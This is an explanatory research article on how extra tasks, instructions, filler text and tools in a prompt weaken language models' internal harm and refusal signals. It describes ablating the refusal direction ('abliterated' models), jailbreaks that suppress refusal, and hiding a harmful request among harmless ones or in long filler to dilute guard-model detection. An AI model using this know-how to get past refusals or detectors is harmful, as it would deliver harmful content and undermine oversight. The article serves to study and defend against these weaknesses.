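# How Concurrent Tasks in One Prompt Affect a Language Model's Internal Safety Representations

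## Refusal and harmfulness as directions inside a language model

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. A model asked to write an email that tricks people into giving away their bank passwords will usually decline. But it may comply if the same request appears between two harmless tasks in one prompt, such as a sum and a menu to translate. Kim, Kim and colleagues found in *Safety in Batches?* (2026) that models that reliably refuse a harmful question by itself often answer it in a batch of harmless ones.

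Researchers can use the numbers a model computes on its way to a reply to read signals that track whether a request is harmful and whether a refusal is coming. Other tasks in the prompt could weaken those signals, shift them into a form that the usual measurements miss, or leave them intact while the model answers anyway. The difference matters in practice because an alarm can use a harm signal that the model doesn't act on, but not one that has disappeared. The question is which of these happens with which kinds of extra material.

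### Tokens, attention and the residual stream

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, it keeps a running list of numbers, a vector called the residual stream. Bigger models have longer vectors. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) gives a length of 1,536 numbers for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 5,120 for a model in the same family with 14 billion.

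The vector then passes through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Every layer reads it and adds to it in two steps. Attention brings in information from other positions, giving more weight to the tokens that bear on the current one. After that a small network, the MLP, works on the position alone. For the vector x at position i:

y = x + Attention(positions 1 to i)

new x = y + MLP(y)

After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream's activations are its values at any stage for a particular input.

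Each position in these models attends only to itself and earlier positions, as "positions 1 to i" indicates, so text after the phishing request cannot alter the activations on the request's own words. If the request comes first in the list, those activations are the same whether ten tasks follow it or none, and any effect of the ten tasks has to arise at later positions. Tasks that come before the request can change how the model processes it from its first word.

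Chat software wraps the user's text in a template, adding a few marker tokens that close the user's turn and open the model's. The model computes the first word of its reply from the last of these markers. For the reply to begin with a refusal, attention must carry information about the phishing request to that last marker, which also receives information about the sum and the menu.

### Measuring a direction, and changing it

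Many properties of text correspond, at least roughly, to directions in the space of activations: moving one way along a line makes the property stronger, and moving the other way makes it weaker. The simplest way to find such a line is the difference in means. A researcher runs a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, records the activation at one layer and one token position for each, averages the two sets, and subtracts:

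d = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

u = d / |d|

Here |d| is the length of d, so u points the same way and has length one. To score a new prompt, the researcher projects its activation x onto u, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results:

score = x · u

As an invented example, suppose each activation has only two numbers, and harmful prompts average (5, 3) while harmless ones average (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives u = (0.6, 0.8). If the phishing request, asked alone, gives the activation (6, 2), its projection onto u is 6 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 5.2. This is close to the harmful average of 5.4 and far from the harmless average of 0.4.

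| Invented prompt | Activation | Projection | Cosine with u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harmless prompt | (2, −1) | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Average harmful prompt | (5, 3) | 5.4 | 0.93 |
| Phishing request, alone | (6, 2) | 5.2 | 0.82 |
| Phishing request, crowded, case A | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 0.82 |
| Phishing request, crowded, case B | (7, −2) | 2.6 | 0.36 |

The last two rows show two possible effects of crowding. In case A, the activation keeps its direction but shrinks to half its length. In case B, it grows slightly and turns away from u. The projection falls to 2.6 in both cases, so a low projection alone is not enough to tell whether the activation shrank or turned. Some researchers, including Kim and colleagues, report cosine similarity, which is the projection divided by the activation's length. This value does not change in case A. Others report the raw projection, so the two sets of figures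 are not interchangeable.

A score only shows that a direction goes along with a property. To find out what depends on the direction, researchers intervene while the model runs. Ablation subtracts the part of the activation that lies along u:

x′ = x − (x · u)u

Applied to the phishing request, this turns (6, 2) into (2.88, −2.16), whose projection is zero. Steering adds a multiple of the direction:

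x′ = x + αu

The number α sets the strength. With α = 5, the average harmless activation moves from (2, −1) to (5, 3), the average harmful activation. The model's response after this change is the result of interest.

### The single refusal direction

Andy Arditi and colleagues ran these interventions for refusal in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and most later work builds on theirs. They studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the differences in mean activations between harmful and harmless instructions, across layers and at the template tokens after the instruction. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they chose the one that performed best under intervention on a separate set of prompts.

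They then tested whether this single direction, in a space of thousands of dimensions, is necessary and sufficient for refusal. When they ablated it at every layer and position, the models mostly complied with harmful instructions. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless ones. Anyone can also write the ablation permanently into a model's weights, and "abliterated" copies of popular open models, which no longer refuse, now circulate publicly.

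Newer models have not all behaved this way. Gupta, Saha and colleagues repeated the tests on five of them in *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026). Ablating the direction clearly lowered refusal of harmful prompts in Command R 7B and slightly lowered it in Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, but raised it in Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 27B. Adding the direction made Qwen and Llama refuse harmless prompts but had no effect in Mistral or Gemma. Some of these differences from the earlier results may come from the method. Gupta and colleagues chose each model's layer by how far apart the harmful and harmless averages lay, whereas the 2024 study chose it by the effects of intervention. Only the Command R direction passed the earlier study's check that ablation leaves replies to harmless prompts mostly unchanged. A poorly chosen layer could produce the same failures as a model in which no single direction controls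 refusal. Either way, a study that tracks a refusal direction in prompts with several tasks should first show that the direction controls refusal in the model being studied.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

The 2024 method also does not establish what its direction represents. The harmful prompts were mostly the ones the models refused, so a direction that separates them from harmless prompts might track either harmful content or a coming refusal, and ordinary examples are not enough to determine which.

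A model's mistakes can show whether it represents harmfulness separately from refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected harmful instructions that a model had accepted and harmless ones that it had refused. They compared the activations for these mistakes with two reference clusters, refused harmful instructions and accepted harmless ones. At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by content, with accepted harmful instructions nearer the refused harmful cluster and refused harmless instructions nearer the accepted harmless cluster. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, they grouped by behaviour, so accepted instructions were nearer the accepted harmless cluster and refused ones nearer the refused harmful cluster. The researchers made this comparison because they had observed that a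 model may stop refusing the same prompt when the template's closing marker is deleted.

Clusters show only correlation, but Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence with an intervention they call the reply inversion task. They append a question to an instruction, asking whether it could cause harm, and tell the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a cake recipe, the model normally answers "No". Steering along the harm direction, taken from the end of the instruction, changes the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a bomb-making request, the model normally answers "Certainly", and in the paper's example, steering along the refusal direction changes this to "No", which is wrong. So the refusal direction seems to promote the words of a refusal whatever the question, while the harm direction changes what the model reports about the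 request. The experiment doesn't support stronger claims about "understanding", since answering "No" in a forced choice is different from declining to help.

The separation is useful for detecting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal in these models but left the harm signal high. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions also barely changed its harm signal. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on that signal, Latent Guard. On Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-based jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate guard model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. However, according to *HARC* (2026), jailbreaks can suppress either the harm or the refusal direction before the reply starts.

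Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. Gupta and colleagues found 0.69 to 0.86 across their five models. These results are compatible because the teams read the activations at different positions. Zhao's team measured harmfulness at the end of the instruction and refusal at the end of the prompt. Gupta's team measured both at the position from which the model begins its reply, where the two kinds of information may largely have merged.

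*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) supports that reading with results from 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. One harm direction came from taking each vector entry's highest value across all the prompt's tokens, and another came from the last token only. At the same layer of the same models, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart (a cosine of roughly 0.3). Projecting the last-token direction out of the activations hardly affected detection from the pooled tokens. The harm score also separated prompts as well in abliterated models, which have had their refusal behavior removed, as in the originals. This is hard to explain if harm and refusal are one signal.

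Llorente-Saguer concludes that a direction found this way is a product of the extraction method and need not be the feature that the model uses. Choosing the position needs even more care when a prompt contains many tasks, because a list of six tasks has six places where an instruction ends. Harm readings taken at the end of the phishing request and at the end of the list can differ, and both can be correct.

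### More than one dimension

Refusal alone involves more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of using the difference in means. They optimized each direction so that adding it made the model refuse, while ablating it made the model answer harmful requests and left its answers to harmless ones unchanged. In the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found cones of such directions with up to five dimensions. Each cone is built from perpendicular refusal directions, and any mixture of them in non-negative proportions also controls refusal. Control became less reliable as they added dimensions, especially in the smaller models.

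Ablating one direction can weaken a perpendicular one in later layers, because those layers combine their inputs non-linearly, so perpendicular directions are not necessarily separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore set a stricter test, in which ablating either direction must leave the other's presence in the activations unchanged at every layer. Several directions passed, and in Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of them together produced more harmful answers than ablating the difference-in-means direction did.

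Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*. They gave Llama 3.1 8B an extra round of safety training and studied how its activations changed. One dominant component of the change predicted refusal. Smaller components responded to features of the wording, such as role-play or a hypothetical story, and some of them influenced the dominant one. Removing the words that triggered these smaller components weakened refusal, even after the extra training. The words around a harmful phrase can evidently affect refusal through features other than harm, and a prompt with several tasks has many such words.

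Models also refuse for different reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to assist with crimes to replying that a question is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different kinds typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6. Steering along any of the 11 produced nearly the same trade-off, with more refusals of both harmful and benign prompts, though the style of the refusal varied. Unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have cosines near zero, so a cosine of 0.5 implies that two directions share a substantial part, and steering strongly along either one also steers along that part. Joad's team found such a shared part when they broke the activations into simpler features. Ablation separated the kinds of refusal more than steering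 did. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated safety refusals, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the incomplete or unsupported requests.

*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) likewise separates refusals based on missing knowledge from those based on safety, and reports that steering works strongly in Llama models but only slightly in Gemma. In models that write out their reasoning before they answer, only part of the decision to refuse is in the residual stream. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reports that when researchers steered such a model toward compliance but kept its original reasoning text, the text partly counteracted the steering.

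The single refusal direction is still useful because intervening on it takes little compute and often has a strong effect on refusal. But when a prompt contains several tasks and the projection onto this direction falls, that measurement alone doesn't establish whether the other dimensions of refusal have fallen too.

### Good rankings and missed alarms

Studies of harm signals usually summarise a score by its AUROC. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) defines this as the probability that a random positive example, here a harmful prompt, scores higher than a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

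AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but an alarm also needs a threshold. For the invented direction described earlier, a threshold of 2.9, halfway between the two averages, separates two harmful prompts that score 4.8 and 5.2 from two harmless ones that score 0.2 and 0.9. If extra tasks lower every score by 2.6, the harmful prompts score 2.2 and 2.6, and the harmless ones −2.4 and −1.7. AUROC is still 1, but the alarm now misses both harmful prompts. Refusal may work like the alarm, if later layers respond only when the signal is strong enough. Harm could therefore "remain decodable" in prompts with many tasks even when the signal is too weak to trigger a refusal.

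AUROC can overstate a detector's usefulness even when the operator can choose the threshold. Since most prompts are harmless, an operator can tolerate very few false alarms, perhaps 1%, and must set the threshold above 99% of harmless scores. A harmful prompt that scores higher than 95% of harmless ones contributes to a high AUROC, but the detector still misses it at that threshold. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) criticizes standard AUROC for giving most of its weight to false-alarm rates that no operator would accept.

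A classifier can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful prompts when few false alarms are allowed. The best direction in Llorente-Saguer's tests had an average AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. ShieldGemma, a guard model with 9 billion parameters, had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30%. Two other guard models beat the fitted direction on both measures. The gap was widest in Gemma 3, where the harm direction from the base model, before its training as a chat assistant, had an AUROC of 0.922 on the chat version but caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts. A direction fitted to the chat version itself caught 75.1%. If training can rotate the harm signal away from a previously fitted direction, adding other tasks to the prompt might do so too. The experiment did not test this, because its prompts were single, clean requests in English.

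A classifier can also score highly by detecting formatting differences between datasets instead of harmfulness. In one of the standard datasets every harmful prompt ends in a full stop, and in a popular harmless dataset almost none do. A classifier that used only final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the punctuation before fitting anything. Prompts with several tasks add numbering, separators and code-like formatting, which create far more opportunities for this kind of error.

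### Four kinds of crowding

A user or developer can add questions, instructions, filler text or tools to a prompt. These additions require different things of the model, so evidence about one does not necessarily apply to another.

In the "more questions" case, the phishing request appears in a list with other questions. Developers create such lists deliberately in batch prompting, where they save computation by putting several independent questions into one prompt and collecting all the answers in one reply. Kim and colleagues take selective refusal as the ideal, meaning that the model declines the harmful item and answers the rest. This complicates the measurement because, if the harmful question comes fourth, a well-behaved model should begin by answering the first. A low refusal score just before the reply would then be consistent with a proper refusal after three answers.

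Extra instructions, such as a required format or tone, add conditions to the model's single goal. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* studies neutral instructions of this kind, which can reduce refusal and seem to shift the geometry of refusal. The model still has only one reply to give, so refusing in full remains sensible.

Filler text, such as a long document or unrelated prose around a single request, lengthens a prompt without adding tasks. Extra questions and instructions also lengthen a prompt, so comparing one question with ten cannot separate the effect of the number of tasks from the effect of prompt length unless the experimenter holds one of them fixed.

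An agent's prompt includes tool schemas, which are structured descriptions of functions such as a wire transfer or a patient-record search, and the model may call one of these functions instead of writing a sentence. Gupta and colleagues provided five functions in each domain and found that the refusal projection was lower with tools than without in four of the five models. Their tool prompts also named specific tools, so the wording changed along with the schemas. Refusals are also harder to score when tools are present, because the model may cite harm or say that it lacks the necessary tool. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these two kinds of refusal, which a simple count would treat alike.

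## The view that safety checks compete for limited capacity

A model that refuses the phishing request on its own, but answers it when it appears between an arithmetic problem and a request for a menu, may lack the capacity to handle all three tasks. On this view, a model has a limited amount of processing to spread over a prompt, and recognising and refusing a harmful request uses some of it. Adding tasks should therefore make refusal less reliable for the same reason that it makes arithmetic less reliable.

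Good evidence shows that ordinary tasks interfere with each other. Most of it dates from 2026 and concerns prompts with more questions or instructions. None of the experiments measured refusal or read a harm signal from the activations, so we can only infer whether a safety check behaves like those tasks.

### Less reasoning for each task

The most direct evidence comes from models that write out their reasoning before they answer. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, gave a model each task alone three times and kept only the tasks it solved every time. They then put 3, 6, 10 or 20 of these tasks, unchanged and all from one dataset, into a single prompt and asked for the answers in order.

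They also scored each answer separately, which addresses the objection that ten tasks simply give a model ten chances to make a mistake. Those extra chances would lower the share of completely correct replies even if the tasks had no effect on one another, but they would not lower the accuracy on each task.

All eight models lost accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, when a prompt contained several questions. With ten questions in a prompt, Claude Opus 5 lost about 7 percentage points on questions selected because it had answered them correctly three times out of three. Lucky guesses during selection don't explain this loss, because the comparison used fresh single-question runs. Lack of space doesn't either, since most responses used under a quarter of the context window. The loss varied widely between models. On the full set of questions, including those a model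 sometimes gets wrong alone, Opus 5 lost only 0.9 points with six questions in a prompt, while a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 25.5.

The amount of reasoning per task fell too. Li and colleagues labelled the tasks Q01, Q02 and so on, told the model to name the label whenever it turned to a task, and counted the tokens that followed each label. Write T(k) for the reasoning tokens that a task receives in a prompt with k tasks. In the seven open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, the ratio roughly followed a power law:

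T(k) / T(1) ≈ k^m

The exponent m ranged from −0.88 to −0.04 across models and datasets, with a median of −0.54. At the median, each of ten tasks keeps about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone (10^−0.54 ≈ 0.29). The table applies the same formula to other group sizes.

| Tasks in prompt | Reasoning kept per task (m = −0.54) | Total reasoning, compared with one task | Kept per task in Qwen3.8 27B (median m = −0.15) | Kept per task if the total were fixed (m = −1) |
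|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55% | 1.7 times | 85% | 33% |
| 6 | 38% | 2.3 times | 76% | 17% |
| 10 | 29% | 2.9 times | 71% | 10% |
| 20 | 20% | 4.0 times | 64% | 5% |

The last column shows what a fixed pool of reasoning would give, and none of the fitted exponents is that steep. Models write more when they have more to do, but the increase is less than proportional. They also had plenty of room left, so "limited capacity" is a slightly misleading name for this effect. Li and colleagues call it an implicit thinking budget and say they do not know what causes it.

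Reasoning shrinks by about the same proportion on every task, but some tasks can still be solved with what remains. Suppose, for example, that a model writes 6,000 tokens on a hard problem given alone and needs at least 2,500 to solve it. In a group of ten, it writes about 1,700 and fails. On a question about a capital city, it might write 200 tokens alone and need only 20, so the 58 it writes in the group are enough. The measured drops in accuracy fit this pattern, and were largest on tasks that had the longest reasoning alone. Accuracy did not fall on two datasets that need little reasoning, one of factual questions with one-word answers and one of yes-or-no questions about everyday knowledge. For most models it rose, perhaps because they overthink such questions when given one at a time.

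To check that shorter reasoning could cause the failures, the team measured how much reasoning the model did on a task in a group, then gave it that task alone and cut its reasoning off at the same length. Accuracy fell, again mostly on the tasks with long reasoning. It fell further than in the group, so cutting reasoning off abruptly does more damage than letting the model shorten it. The test shows that shorter reasoning is enough to produce this kind of failure, but it doesn't rule out that the other tasks in the group also lower accuracy.

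Training affects how much accuracy a model loses when it reasons less. Li and colleagues compared three training stages of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and found that reasoning shrank at similar rates in all three. After the last stage, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model lost much less accuracy from the same reduction in reasoning. When a prompt contained twenty maths problems, most models reasoned less about the later ones and lost more accuracy on them, though Qwen3.8 27B did not.

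### The number of items and the length of the text

In *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing*, Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados (2026) used padding to separate the effect of more items from the effect of longer text. They gave 16 models between 2 and 2,000 items, such as film reviews, and asked for a total, such as the number of positive reviews. All the models had judged each item correctly when it was given on its own. The success rate declined slowly up to about 100 items and then collapsed. At 1,000 or more items, no model gave the right total more than 40% of the time.

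Chen and colleagues then added a few irrelevant sentences about grass and sky to every item, which raised the average length from 136 to 326 tokens. This hardly changed success for a given number of items. Across the main experiments, success had a rank correlation of −0.61 with the number of items and −0.37 with total length. With the number of items held fixed, the correlation with length nearly vanished.

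This is good evidence against length as the main cause, but weaker evidence for a shared limit, because only an exactly correct total counted as a success. A model that judges 99.9% of reviews correctly would get all 1,000 right only 37% of the time, even if the reviews had no effect on each other. Some models, though, made too many mistakes for rare slips to explain. When the models were asked for a verdict on each item, Grok 4 Fast's faulty runs contained an average of 117 wrong verdicts on items it had judged correctly alone, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's contained between five and six. Crowding seems to have lowered accuracy on individual items in some models, while in others the failures came mostly from rare errors accumulating over many items.

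Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, kept the text almost the same and changed how much of it the model had to track. They gave models a long stream of updates to 46 named quantities, like a patient's log of changing blood pressure and heart rate, and asked for the latest value of some or all of them. Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when asked for two quantities, but was right less than 5% of the time when asked for all 46. Accuracy fell less in larger models, while a longer context window made no measurable difference.

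Wang and Sun conclude that models have a single limited resource, much like human working memory. Their evidence is behavioural. When the models made errors, they mostly gave an earlier value of the same quantity, which suggests a more specific problem than a shortage. Psychologists call this proactive interference, where old information makes it harder to recall similar new information. If safety checks are subject to the same interference, the similarity of the tasks should matter as well as their number. A request for a phishing email might be harder to detect among nine other requests for emails to bank customers than among nine sums. This is a guess based on the memory task, which contained no harmful content.

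### Many rules, and one rule under load

A safety policy is a kind of instruction, even if training has built it into the model, so the number of instructions a model can follow at once is relevant. This number is hard to interpret when the instructions all apply to the same text, because each added instruction can make the others harder to follow. A 20-word limit, for instance, makes it harder to write four paragraphs. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) avoids this problem by using rules that cannot conflict. Each rule required replacing one word with another in a meaningless text, and a program checked every replacement. Across 642,430 replacements, GPT-4o mini could follow 37 or 38 rules with 95% accuracy, and 18 or 19 when the text was as dense with replacements as possible. The estimate is precise, but it covers only one small, old model, and newer models may be able to follow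 many more rules.

A rival explanation for such results is that each rule has its own chance of failing and these chances compound. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 36 constraints on 15 models and found that failures compound almost as independent errors would. The models did better than independent errors would predict when given few constraints, and were within about one point of that prediction when given twelve.

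The two explanations can combine, as in figures that Kutomanov quotes from earlier work by Harada and colleagues. GPT-4o satisfied a single formatting requirement 94% of the time. With ten requirements, it satisfied each one 85% of the time and all ten together only 21% of the time. If the requirements had failed independently at their original rate, it would have satisfied all ten 54% of the time (0.94^10). At the lower rate, the figure is about 20% (0.85^10), close to the observed 21%. Multiplication therefore explains roughly half of the fall from 94% to 21%, and the rest comes from the model meeting each requirement less reliably when there are others. Only this second effect matters for safety, because a user who hides one harmful request in a list needs only the check on that request to fail, and the chance of that does not grow just because other things could also go wrong.

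Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, tested how well models follow one rule as other tasks are added, which is closer to the situation of a safety check. Each of the 90 test prompts asked for a piece of writing with a formatting rule, such as using only capital letters, and Mittal added trivia questions, maths problems or an article to summarise. Adding five maths problems reduced compliance with the rule from 86% to 67% in o4-mini, from 89% to 72% in DeepSeek-V3.1 and from 89% to 70% in Llama 3.3 70B. Adding one trivia question reduced it by 1 to 6 percentage points.

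The effect depended largely on the kind of rule. Adding one maths problem lowered DeepSeek's compliance with a rule to end on a set phrase by 50 points, but no model got worse at avoiding forbidden words. Each kind of rule had only six prompts, so the individual figures are rough. Mittal compares the pattern to prospective memory, people's ability to remember to do something later. The closing phrase is due once, hundreds of tokens after the instruction, while a ban on certain words applies at every token.

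This comparison gives mixed predictions for refusal. "Never help with fraud" is a prohibition, and models still followed prohibitions. But when the phishing request comes fourth in a list, refusing it means interrupting a series of helpful answers at a specific point. That looks more like the closing phrase, though nobody tested a rule of that sort.

Mittal's proposed mechanism is "representational competition", in which the demanding task fills up the activations and leaves the rule with less influence. The study did not read any activations, so this remains a hypothesis. In its most striking result, o4-mini's maths accuracy was 93% on one problem without a formatting rule and 27% on three problems with one, so the drop cannot be attributed to the rule alone. Accuracy was 54% with five problems and a rule, but it should not recover as the work increases if limited capacity is the cause.

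A more careful test of sharing found only a small effect. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, measured how long a row of identical symbols a model can count, then repeated the test while the model did a second task. As controls, they used extra text of similar length that required little work. Following a chain of pointers cut Claude Sonnet 5's counting range to 67% of normal, well below the controls. A grid puzzle cut Gemini 3.7 Flash's range to 81%, but a control of the same length cut it to 91%, and the difference could be noise. The other second tasks had no clear effect beyond the controls. In single runs, a simpler puzzle seemed to cut the range by about a third, but that effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement five times. They say their evidence does not distinguish a shared resource from other ways two tasks can interfere.

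### How tasks combine in the activations

The evidence so far is about what models write. For tasks to compete inside the model, the activations for one task would have to weaken or displace those for another. Two older studies looked at whether something like this happens.

Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, worked with task vectors. When a prompt gives several examples of a task, such as adding two numbers, the activations at a certain layer come to encode what the model should do, and researchers can copy that vector into another prompt to make the model perform the task there. Xiong's team mixed examples of different tasks and then gave one input that any of them could apply to. In Llama 3 8B, the resulting task vectors lay between the vectors for the separate tasks, and closer to whichever task had more examples. The researchers also built such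 mixtures by hand:

v = λv₁ + (1 − λ)v₂

Here v₁ and v₂ are the vectors for two tasks, and λ is the share of the first. Inserting v made the model assign probability to both tasks' answers. It also made irrelevant answers more likely than a real mixed prompt did, so averaging explains only part of what the model does.

Tasks do compete in an average of this kind, because their shares add up to one. Suppose the harm signal just before the reply were a similar average over the tasks in a list. In the invented example from the previous section, the phishing request has a projection of 5.2 on the harm direction, harmless prompts average 0.4, and an alarm goes off above 2.9. An equal mixture of the phishing request and one harmless task would score 2.8, just too low to set off the alarm. An equal mixture of the phishing request and nine harmless tasks would score 0.88.

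A list of tasks may not work like this. In Xiong and colleagues' prompts, the tasks were alternative readings of a single input, so the model had to split its next-word probabilities among them. A model given a list can do the sum first and the email later. Layers can also add to the residual stream without removing anything. If the components for harm and translation are close to perpendicular, both can be present at full strength, and the harm projection stays at 5.2. The harm component would still be a smaller part of a longer vector, which could matter because most current models rescale the vector to a standard length before each layer processes it.

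The other study, *The Geometry of Prompting* (Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues, 2025), suggests that the layer matters. The researchers used sentences labelled for sentiment, topic and intent. They prompted a model to classify one of these and measured how easily a linear boundary could separate the categories of the others. At the last token, more examples of the requested task made the unrequested categories easier to separate in the earlier layers and harder to separate in the final ones. The researchers describe a trade-off, in which the model loses features not needed for its output as it prepares that output.

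Users almost never ask a model to label harm. If harm behaves like sentiment does when a prompt asks about topics, a long series of other tasks could leave the harm signal readable in the middle layers but blur it in the last ones. However, each of Kirsanov's prompts set only one task, and the models had not been instruction-tuned. A chat model has learned to refuse harmful requests, so it may treat harm as relevant to every prompt.

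Dai and Fan found a similar split in six open-weight models. Once a row of symbols was too long for the model to count, readings from an early layer still rose with the true number, though less steeply, while readings from the last layer fell. The early layer therefore kept some information about the count that did not reach the answer. Counting is very different from judging harm, but the result is a reason to read safety signals at several depths before concluding that crowding has removed them.

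### From ordinary tasks to a safety check

If safety checks behave like the tasks in the study by Li and colleagues, adding tasks to a prompt should affect the checks on plain and subtle requests differently. Performance did not degrade on tasks that needed little reasoning, and recognizing that a bare request for a phishing email is harmful is probably one of those tasks. Harm and refusal directions are readable at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, so a smaller reasoning budget cannot weaken that signal. A model could therefore keep refusing such a request in a list of ten.

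A model is more likely to miss the harm in subtle requests. A user might ask for a message for a staff security drill and mention only later that the recipients are another company's customers. Suppose a model uses 1,000 tokens on this request when it is the only task and needs 500 to connect the two facts. With ten tasks, it would have about 290 for this request and might write the message without making that connection. On this inference, the harmful requests that a model misses in crowded prompts should mostly be the ones that take it longest to judge alone.

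The batch failures that Kim and colleagues found fit that prediction poorly. The models reliably refused the same questions when each was asked alone, which suggests the questions were not hard to judge. If so, a shortage of reasoning is a poor explanation for the failures, and the capacity view needs some other limit, perhaps one in the activations. It also needs another limit for models that answer without writing out any reasoning, since they have no reasoning budget to divide.

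Defenders of the capacity view can reply that in Li's experiments the user asked for every task, and the model had to produce an answer for each. Nobody asks for a safety check, and a reply without one looks complete, so a model that conserves capacity may skip the check even if it would have used little capacity. Research by Rodionov and colleagues, which Li and colleagues cite, gives this some support. It found that adding other tasks or irrelevant text can shorten a model's reasoning and reduce how much it checks its own work, which is optional in the same sense. If safety checks disappear in this way, even obviously harmful requests could get through, and the written reasoning should show the model discussing how to phrase the phishing email but not whether to write it.

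Varying the difficulty of the other tasks would also test this view. If tasks share a limited capacity, nine hard maths problems should weaken a safety check more than nine easy sums of the same length. If the limit depends only on the number of tasks, both sets should have the same effect. Li's groups do not show which is right, because each came from a single dataset and none contained anything harmful.

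## The view that harmless text dilutes the harm signal

On the dilution view, the crowding comes mostly from filler text. The harmful words become a smaller share of what the model reads, so less of their signal reaches the position that determines the model's response. Pasting an encyclopedia article around the phishing request should therefore make a large difference. If tasks compete for capacity instead, the article should make little difference, because it gives the model nothing to solve. Most of the direct evidence comes from guard models, which classify text and don't refuse anything themselves.

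### Why attention runs thin

Each attention layer contains several heads, which work in parallel and weight the earlier tokens differently. At the deciding position, a head computes a score s for every token it can attend to. The softmax function then turns the scores into weights:

aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / [exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ)]

These weights always add up to one. The head uses them to average a set of vectors, one computed from each token's activation:

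output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Every token of pasted text adds a term to the softmax denominator, so the attention weights on the harmful words fall even if their scores stay the same. The attention layer's output then carries less information from those words. This output is added to the residual stream, so later layers receive weaker evidence of harm. In a guard model, the margin by which "unsafe" outscores "safe" shrinks, and the verdict changes if the margin drops below zero.

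Suppose a prompt has 50 harmful tokens, and a head gives each of them 20 times the weight of a harmless token. Among n harmless tokens, the harmful ones together receive:

share = (50 × 20) / (50 × 20 + n)

The table shows this calculation for progressively longer prompts. Its last column assumes that the score at the deciding position is an attention-weighted average of the earlier invented scores, 5.2 for the phishing request and 0.4 for harmless text. The alarm goes off when this score is above 2.9.

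| Harmless tokens | Attention on the 50 harmful tokens | Invented harm score |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 83% | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 4,000 | 20% | 1.4 |
| 16,000 | 6% | 0.7 |
| 32,000 | 3% | 0.5 |

Attention on the harmful tokens falls about 27-fold from the first row to the last, and the alarm stops working before the prompt reaches 1,000 harmless tokens.

A head can counteract this dilution only by scoring the harmful tokens further above the rest. A weight 20 times larger corresponds to a score gap of about 3.0 (the natural logarithm of 20). To keep 83% of the attention on the harmful tokens among 32,000 harmless ones, the head would need a gap of about 8.1. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required gap grows with the logarithm of the context length, so it grows slowly but without limit.

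Attention scores in real models do have a limit. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, the attention weight on every token must eventually fall towards zero as the input grows. They also measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores while the small open model Gemma 2B read about 4,000 tokens of code. The gap averaged 5.7 across heads. At that gap, the 50 harmful tokens could get at most 32% of the attention among 32,000 harmless ones. But one head had a gap of 14.8, which could keep almost all of the attention on the harmful tokens. Dilution is therefore certain at some length, but it may not have begun by 32,000 tokens in the heads that matter for the harm signal.

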